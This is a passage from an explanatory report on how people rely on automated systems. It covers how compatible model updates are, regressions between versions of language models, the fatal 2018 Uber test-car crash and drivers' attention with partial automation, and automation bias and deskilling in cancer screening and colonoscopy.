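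So the experiment demonstrates a temporary loss whose size depends on how quickly users relearn. Players saw the result of every decision at once. A doctor may hear about a readmission weeks later, or never if the patient goes to another hospital, so relearning could take much longer. But the doctor knows something about medicine and may recognise bad advice about an elderly patient, which the players could not do. The players were also workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had used Marvin for 75 rounds and faced errors that followed a simple rule. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn such rules less well when the rules involve more features or the errors are partly random. Real models tend to err in messier ways, so their users have less reliable knowledge for an update to invalidate.

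### How compatible are ordinary updates?

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether ordinary retraining produces incompatible updates. They compared models trained on 200 examples with new ones trained on 5,000. The models predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in hospital. They measured performance by the *ROC score*, which for the hospital task is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They averaged the results over 500 runs.

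| Task | Type of model | Old ROC | New ROC | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital deaths | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital deaths | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

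Every update improved the ROC score, but none was close to fully compatible with the model it replaced. In the most striking case, the simpler hospital model's score rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems. The ROC score measures how well a model ranks patients, whereas compatibility depends on the cut-off above which the model predicts death. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example in which both models rank patients perfectly, yet compatibility can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the new model's cut-off. A compatibility of 0.40 means that the new model was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one got right. If the old model was right in a share *a* of all cases, the new model's accuracy was therefore at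 most 1 − 0.6*a*, which exceeds *a* only if *a* is below 62.5%. So, roughly speaking, either the old hospital model was poor or the new one was less accurate at the cut-off used, despite its better ranking. In the second case, a plain accuracy test would have revealed the problem.

Ötles and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on a cut-off. It uses pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived, and measures the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. An update from 0.68 to 0.77 can't score below 66%. In their experiments on the same hospital data, ordinary updates scored about 95%. Their old models had more training data than Bansal's, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an update is less risky for a ward that uses a model to rank patients than the figure of 0.40 implies. For an alarm that goes off above a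 fixed risk, the original score is more relevant. Neither paper tested its hospital models on clinicians.

### A penalty on new errors

A developer can make updates more compatible by changing how the new model learns. Training normally minimises a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the truth. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the cases that the old model got right

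If λ is 1, a case the old model got right counts twice as much as one it got wrong. Training therefore favors keeping the old successes over fixing the old failures, which lowers accuracy. In the experiments, the first gains in compatibility reduced performance only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it a lot. Training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and its stated probabilities were less reliable.

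Ötles and colleagues used a similar penalty to raise their pairwise score from 94.7% to 96.6%, with no statistically significant loss of ROC. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists other methods, such as combining several models or choosing between the old and new predictions case by case.

Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, gave extra weight to the cases a particular user sees. They imagine a doctor who specialises in moles on the face and uses a program that identifies cancerous ones. An update raises the program's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% on faces. This doctor would be worse off even after learning exactly where the new version fails, because it is less accurate for the doctor's own patients. Personalising the penalty improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by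 around 20% on average, and by over 300% for one user. Most users gained much less, and the study used existing datasets, such as students' answers to exercises, and did not test how people respond to an update.

Developers could instead tell users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt this is practical when updates are frequent, and point out that developers often cannot summarise the changes in terms people can understand.

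### Do users notice?

Users may not notice a model update unless they are told about it. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs using face recognition. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the researchers randomly chose a Microsoft model from 2017 or a much better one from 2021. When participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search, they were right 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

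Participants found 63% of the correct matches among the new model's results, compared with 56% for the old model, and were not detectably more likely to accept a wrong match. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but these percentages cover only the correct matches that each model returned. The new model returned 76% of all correct matches and the old one 54%, so the benefit to the search as a whole was probably larger.

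This did not directly test Bansal's argument, because participants had no time to learn either model's weaknesses before it changed. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification website could switch between the two models for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. One user reported that a face the old model had ranked second was missing from the new model's results, but the user could still find it because both models were available.

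### New versions of language models

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The share of the old model's correct answers that become negative flips is 100% minus the compatibility score. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips between successive versions of four families of small open language models. From Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose by 2.1 percentage points, but 365 of the 1,245 answers that had been right (29.3%) became wrong. About 430 wrong answers must have become right to produce the net gain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only 2.6% of the right answers became wrong.

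The difference between the two tests matters for users. Qwen2.5 answered only about 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses that nobody would have learned to rely on. The lost answers were concentrated among questions on which the old model had low confidence. That pattern was weaker in mathematics and programming, where some losses would have been harder to anticipate. All the models were small, and Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning, so the rates may not apply to leading models.

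More recent commercial models also get wrong some answers that earlier versions got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared models' grades of how relevant passages were to a search query with grades from human assessors. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the assessors more often than version 3.1 did, but misgraded 5.7% of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly. The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. On one set of passages, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 56% to 36% under one prompt and raised it from 39% to 45% under another. Developers use models to grade other models in tests, so updating the grader can change a measured score when nothing else has changed.

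Developers who build products on a language model face a problem like the doctor's. They write a prompt, try it out and add instructions until the product behaves as they want, and they often leave out whatever the model already does unasked. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 requirements for three such products on successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Combinations of prompt and requirement did worse after an update in 22.9% of cases. Performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left unstated, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. (A later GPT-4o update had more serious effects; see "The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew".) Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models followed instructions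 less reliably as the list grew.

These language-model studies only counted changed answers and did not measure harm to users. Some changes merely make text harder to skim, but a travel assistant that stopped mentioning visas could leave people stranded at a border. To find out whether an update made things worse, researchers would have to record users' decisions before and after it and how often users caught the new errors. Bansal's game did this with small sums of money at stake, but there seems to be no comparable study of a language model in ordinary use.

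The risk may be greater when the user is another program, because a program doesn't learn where the updated model makes its errors. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check of several Claude models in which some versions returned empty data or wrote in the wrong programming language on tasks that required a fixed format. Errors like these often crash the receiving program, so somebody notices. A wrong value in the right format is more dangerous because the program can accept it without crashing.

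### Keeping the old version

The simplest protection is to postpone the update. Developers can often do this by choosing a dated version of the model, which stays fixed, over a general name such as "gpt-4o", which the provider may redirect to a newer model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats use of the general name as a design fault and recommends the dated version. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) says developers should also rerun their own tests at every update, since otherwise they may learn of a problem only when users complain. Those tests need to compare the versions case by case, because an average can rise while hundreds of answers get worse.

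Staying with the old version also means keeping its errors. As a compromise, Sheng and Lu went back to the old model for the 10% of questions where the new model's answers seemed most likely to have got worse. They reported three trials that picked these questions using signals based on comparing the two versions. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old model also gave wrong answers to some questions that the new one would have answered correctly.

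## Test cars and driver assistance: fewer false alarms, less attentive drivers

Someone supervising a self-driving car, much like Bainbridge's plant operators, watches equipment that mostly works and has to take over within seconds when it doesn't. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its supervisor had been looking at a phone. Uber had restricted the car's emergency braking so it wouldn't react violently to false alarms, and relied on the supervisor to deal with real emergencies. Millions of drivers now supervise simpler systems in their own cars. There is fairly good evidence that they pay less attention as they get used to these systems, but much weaker evidence that they crash more.

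### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a dry road with street lights. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software tracked her by radar and by lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

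| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
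| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

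Radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, early enough for the car to stop. But the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians to do this.

The software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. It then held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but got no alert that it had begun. After that second, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded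 an alarm and slowed gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. Uber had therefore restricted emergency braking, although Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* and other early accounts suggest that it was switched off altogether.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than those accounts imply, and the four seconds of confused classification mattered far more. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Full braking, which the police put at 0.92 g on that road, would have stopped it in about 21 metres, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. But the software's limits kept it from braking that hard or that suddenly, so braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 30 to 35 mph.

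The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both problems and left the factory braking on.

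### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told investigators that it held back braking because false alarms might cause what NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* calls "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". That was a reasonable fear. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars under computer control, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed unnecessary braking. But *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* says a car that often brakes hard is "actually a bit dangerous" because other drivers follow too closely.

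Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that an obstacle is real. Braking hard for nothing does an average harm *F*, and failing to brake for a real obstacle does a much greater harm *H*. Braking is then the better choice if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

If *H* is 100 times *F*, the car should brake whenever *p* is above about 1%, which would make for a very jerky ride. Now add a supervisor who deals with a share *c* of the real obstacles that the software ignores. The expected harm from not braking falls to (1 − *c*)*H*, so the car should brake only if

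*p* > *F* / (*F* + (1 − *c*)*H*)

With a supervisor who catches 99% of these obstacles, the threshold rises to 50%, and most false alarms disappear. But if the supervisor really catches only half of them, the threshold should be about 2%. A car set to 50% would ignore many real obstacles that the supervisor also misses.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms without making the software better at recognising people. The supervisor has to do more, but a test that counts only false alarms will show an improvement. Software that recognises people better can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber also dropped action suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Chatbot developers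 face a similar trade-off when they try to reduce false refusals (see "Chatbots that refuse less").

### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each of Uber's test cars. One sat ready to take the wheel, while the other watched a laptop and logged anything unusual. In September and October, after installing a tablet that made logging easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said this allowed it to run more test cars. The change therefore removed a safeguard while increasing the amount of test driving. Uber's fleet had driven two million miles by December 2017 and added the next million "at an even faster clip", according to a New York Times report quoted by CityLab (2018).

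In Tempe, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

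The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
- Uber's lack of adequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seems to work
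- Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The board attributed Uber's three failings to an inadequate safety culture. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber still identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It fired nine and retrained the rest.

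The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency, and cites research in which people were worse at detecting failures when a system seldom failed. It's less clear that this explains the Tempe crash, because Uber's car was not very reliable. 12 News, citing the New York Times, reported that in early 2018 operators were still taking over more often than the company's target of once every 13 miles. The test loop was 11.2 miles long, so operators would have taken over about once a lap. Perhaps most of those interventions were too minor to remind anyone of the danger. The operator had driven the loop 73 times under computer control without a serious crash, and might also have watched television in a less reliable car. Nobody compared how attentive operators were with earlier and later versions of the software, so the crash can't show that better automation made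 them less attentive.

### What Uber was measuring

Uber tracked how far its cars went between interventions and between "bad experiences", meaning hard braking, jerks or anything else that might startle a passenger. In one week of March 2017, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions and 2 miles between bad experiences on one Arizona route, and 1.3 and 7 miles on another, as Anand reported in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Uber also counted "critical" interventions, which included those that prevented a likely collision. This count came closer to measuring safety than the others did, and on the second route Uber recorded no critical interventions in 449 miles.

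Miles per intervention depends as much on the roads and the operators as on the software. A company's score will probably fall if it starts testing in the rain or tells its operators to take over whenever they feel uneasy. The easiest way to improve the score is to intervene less. After the crash, Uber acknowledged in its safety report of November 2018 that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", according to Business Insider. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) reports that Robbie Miller, a manager who had warned Uber's executives about operator training five days before the crash, later called the measure "not meaningful in terms of safety".

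Total distance driven is no better as a measure, because one death is too few to estimate a rate precisely. Uber's test cars had one death in roughly three million miles, compared with a US average of about one in 85 million. The 95% confidence interval for Uber's true rate runs from about one in 500,000 miles to one in 120 million, which includes the US average.

Only press reports link the braking restrictions to the smoothness of the ride. Business Insider spoke to seven unnamed current and former employees and read internal emails. It reported that in November 2017 a product manager sent engineers a document on "rider-experience metrics" that allowed one bad experience per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. Some employees believed that managers wanted a smooth ride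 to impress Uber's new chief executive. But the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email. They wrote that an emergency manoeuvre was dangerous if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention.

The NTSB's reports confirm the concern about false alarms but not the pressure for a smoother ride. There are no public figures for false alarms or bad experiences before and after the change, so its benefit is unknown. The evidence does indicate that within about two months Uber both made its cars depend more on the operator's attention and removed the second person from the car. After the crash, Uber's audit recommended changing its measures of operators' performance so that they rewarded safety and attentiveness, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*.

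### How attention changes with use

Unlike Uber's operators, who were paid to watch the road, most people who supervise automation are ordinary drivers using *partial automation*. These systems steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are the best-known examples.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) studied 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ten people drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The other ten drove a Volvo that also had Pilot Assist, which steers to keep the car in its lane. At first, drivers were about as attentive with the automation on as off. After a month, those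 using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to take both hands off the wheel or do something like use a phone as they had been at the start. They were also 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

The study followed the same people over time, so it is good evidence that familiarity reduces attention. But the Volvo's system stayed the same throughout, so the drivers' experience changed, not the quality of the automation. The study was also small, and drivers who take both hands off the wheel may still see a hazard.

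Carmakers use reminders to keep drivers attentive, but drivers learn to respond to them without paying more attention. In an IIHS study released in September 2024, 14 people drove Teslas for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and setting off 3,858 reminders. Over time, they became better at responding before a reminder escalated, but they also spent more of the time around the reminders looking away from the road or doing other things. A carmaker that judged attention by how quickly drivers responded would have concluded that their attention was improving.

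*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019) followed 21 Teslas in everyday use and came to a more reassuring conclusion. The owners used Autopilot for about 35% of their miles and still took over appropriately in thousands of tricky situations. But the researchers found those situations by examining the moments when drivers took over, so their method recorded the hazards that drivers noticed better than the ones they missed.

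None of these studies tested the prediction of Dell'Acqua's model that people watch less closely when the automation makes fewer errors. Researchers could test this by giving similar drivers either an older or a newer version of the same system, without telling them which, and using cabin cameras to compare where they look. To find out whether the newer version is more dangerous, they would also have to measure how often drivers missed its remaining errors.

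### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

Tesla told E&E News' *Feds* that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance." For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot and one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it. It gave the US average as one per 670,000 miles.

These figures are hard to compare. People mostly used Autopilot on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets even without it. Teslas are newer than the average car, and their owners differ from the average driver. Tesla mainly counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, whereas the national figure comes from police reports, which include milder crashes. Drivers also tend to turn the system off, or leave it off, in conditions they think it can't handle.

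Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, used earlier Tesla figures to estimate how much such differences matter. Before any adjustment, cars on Autopilot appeared to crash 43% less often than Teslas driven with only active safety features. Adjusting for road type reduced that gap to 10%, and adjusting for drivers' ages as well made the crash rate on Autopilot 11% higher. The adjustments relied on rough assumptions about who was driving and where, so the last figure isn't good evidence that Autopilot causes crashes, but it does show that the original comparison is not enough to conclude that Autopilot prevents them.

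Insurers' data avoid some of these problems, because they allow comparisons between similar cars with and without a feature. In 2024, the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW models prevented more crashes than simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, already did. They also didn't find that it increased crashes. If attention does fall, the resulting harm may so far roughly cancel any safety benefit from the automation, or both effects may be too small to detect.

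Emergency braking acts only when something has gone wrong, so it gives drivers less reason to stop watching the road than partial automation does.

### US investigations in late 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has investigated Tesla's systems for years. It closed a large investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. In 59 of them, it found the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the impact, about as long as Herzberg was visible to Uber's sensors. Tesla had already recalled two million cars in 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention.

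More recent investigations concern Full Self-Driving, mainly the system's own mistakes. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining 2.88 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it escalated a separate investigation of 3.2 million cars over concerns that the system may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). Since 2016, the agency has also opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was on, with about two dozen reported deaths. These numbers don't give a crash rate, because they don't include how far people drove with the systems on or how many crashes the systems prevented.

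A crash in June 2026 shows why not every crash with automation on should be counted as a failure of automation. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that a driver assistance system had been engaged. Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, replied that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, reaching 73 mph. Campbell (2026) reported in July that investigators had confirmed the override, in *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash*. So this was not a case of a driver trusting the system too much and failing to step in. A driver whose foot has been off the pedals for a long time might be more likely to press the wrong one, but there is no public evidence that this happened in Katy.

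Two other fatal crashes followed unexplained stops in October 2025, when one Tesla stopped in a live motorway lane in Florida and another in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Popa (2026) notes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm driver assistance was engaged. A false alarm, a system fault or an unresponsive driver could have caused each stop.

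Tesla redacted its account of both crashes, along with the software version. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths and again raised the problem of redacted federal records. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether a crash happened before or after an update, so they can't check whether drivers became less careful as the system improved. Tesla could check, because it knows which version each car was running.

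## Computer-assisted cancer screening

Cancer screening is easier to study than driving, because hospitals record what doctors decided and later find out which patients had cancer. Researchers can therefore check whether software that is good at spotting cancer makes screening better. Early software of this kind led American radiologists to recall more healthy women without clearly finding more cancers. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists using a newer AI found more cancers with much less work. Another finding, which is disputed, is that doctors who get used to AI become worse at working without it.

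### Software that marked too much

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for a radiologist to review. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

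NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes a study of CAD's effects in ordinary practice by Joshua Fenton and colleagues, published that year in the New England Journal of Medicine. The researchers collected 429,345 mammograms, taken between 1998 and 2002, from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare readings with and without it.

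After CAD was adopted, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician. Radiologists recalled 32% more women for further tests, and the share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. 20% more women had a biopsy, but CAD had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. Overall accuracy, measured by an ROC score like the one in Bansal's experiments, also fell.

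A three-point fall in specificity matters because almost everyone screened is healthy. In this study, about 5 in 1,000 mammograms were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. False alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 healthy women. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 156 unnecessary recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for every additional woman diagnosed because of it. These figures imply about one extra cancer found per 5,000 mammograms, and even that gain could have been due to chance.

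CAD could mark most cancers in a test and still fail to improve screening, because the test left out most of what a radiologist must do with the marks. Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every cancer that CAD marked. A correct mark helps only if the radiologist had overlooked the cancer and then believes the mark. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites one study in which CAD detected no cancers that the radiologist hadn't already noticed. The cancers that CAD did help to find may have been mainly the least dangerous ones, which had not spread from where they began and in some cases never would.

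The problem lay more in the measure than in the radiologists' attention, because a score that counts marked cancers but ignores false marks can rise while the tool becomes less useful. There is no sign that radiologists looked less carefully. If anything, they took too many of the marks seriously.

Fenton's study wasn't randomised, only seven facilities in it adopted CAD, and their radiologists were new to it. In 2008, Gromet's team found that CAD raised the sensitivity of radiologists reading alone (the share of cancers they catch) with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. But a 2011 follow-up to Fenton's study again found lower specificity with no gain in cancers detected. A study of 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009 found almost the same specificity with CAD (91.6%) as without it (91.4%), but lower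 sensitivity (85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without). Perhaps radiologists had learned to ignore the false marks by then, which would have removed the harm without producing a benefit. All these studies compared CAD with no CAD, so they can't show that a better version did more harm than a worse one.

### When the AI is wrong

Radiologists who do trust an AI may accept its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

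| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Nobody read the same mammograms without suggestions, a limitation Diagnostic Imaging also reports, so some of the gap may be due to those 12 cases being harder. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice. The AI was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, and radiologists who used such a program for months would probably learn to distrust it.

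AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment, published by Yan Chen and colleagues in July 2026. Ten readers judged 60 cases unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded only small changes in these cases. With the AI, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These averages could hide a larger change at the spot where the cancer was. But they suggest that many readers still looked at the scan and took the lack of an AI mark as a reason to dismiss what they saw.

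On 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas a simple tendency to obey the AI would have lowered it. On one of these scans, the AI had given its marks suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. Readers may have found the low scores reassuring. Chen and colleagues advise vendors to concentrate on missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but without showing more marks. Readers took 34 seconds over a case with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over a case with none. Adjusting the threshold is unlikely to be enough to reduce missed cancers without adding marks.

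In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm on a scan, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the results are weak evidence that experience can protect readers completely.

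Wrong suggestions can do great damage in individual cases without making the AI harmful overall. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and, as in Chen's experiment, readers' sensitivity on those cancers drops by 32 points. Their overall sensitivity stays the same if the AI raises their sensitivity on the other 90% by about 3.6 points. If a better version misses only 5%, the gain needed falls to about 1.7 points, unless readers trust that version more and their sensitivity drops further on the cancers it misses. None of these experiments varied the AI's accuracy, so they don't show whether readers would trust a more accurate AI more.

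### Do doctors lose their skill?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

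| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The 6-point fall in detection in colonoscopies without AI was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Detection was also lower with AI than before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. A reader who compared only the last two columns would miss both declines and conclude that AI had improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have already grown used to it.

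The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the four centres to take more patients from the waiting list. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not rule out that the doctors were simply more rushed.

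The later patients were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The two centres with the highest initial rates (29.4% and 39.7%) had the largest drops, which would be expected if chance had raised their initial rates.

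The low detection rate with the AI on is a further reason to suspect a general decline. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 20%. If the Polish doctors had been as good as before and their AI had helped that much, they would have found adenomas in about 34% of colonoscopies with the AI on, not 25.3%. Either the doctors' worse performance without AI carried over to colonoscopies with it, or something else was lowering detection in both.

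It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was almost identical before and after AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063), and the doctors working without AI found six cancers before and eight after.

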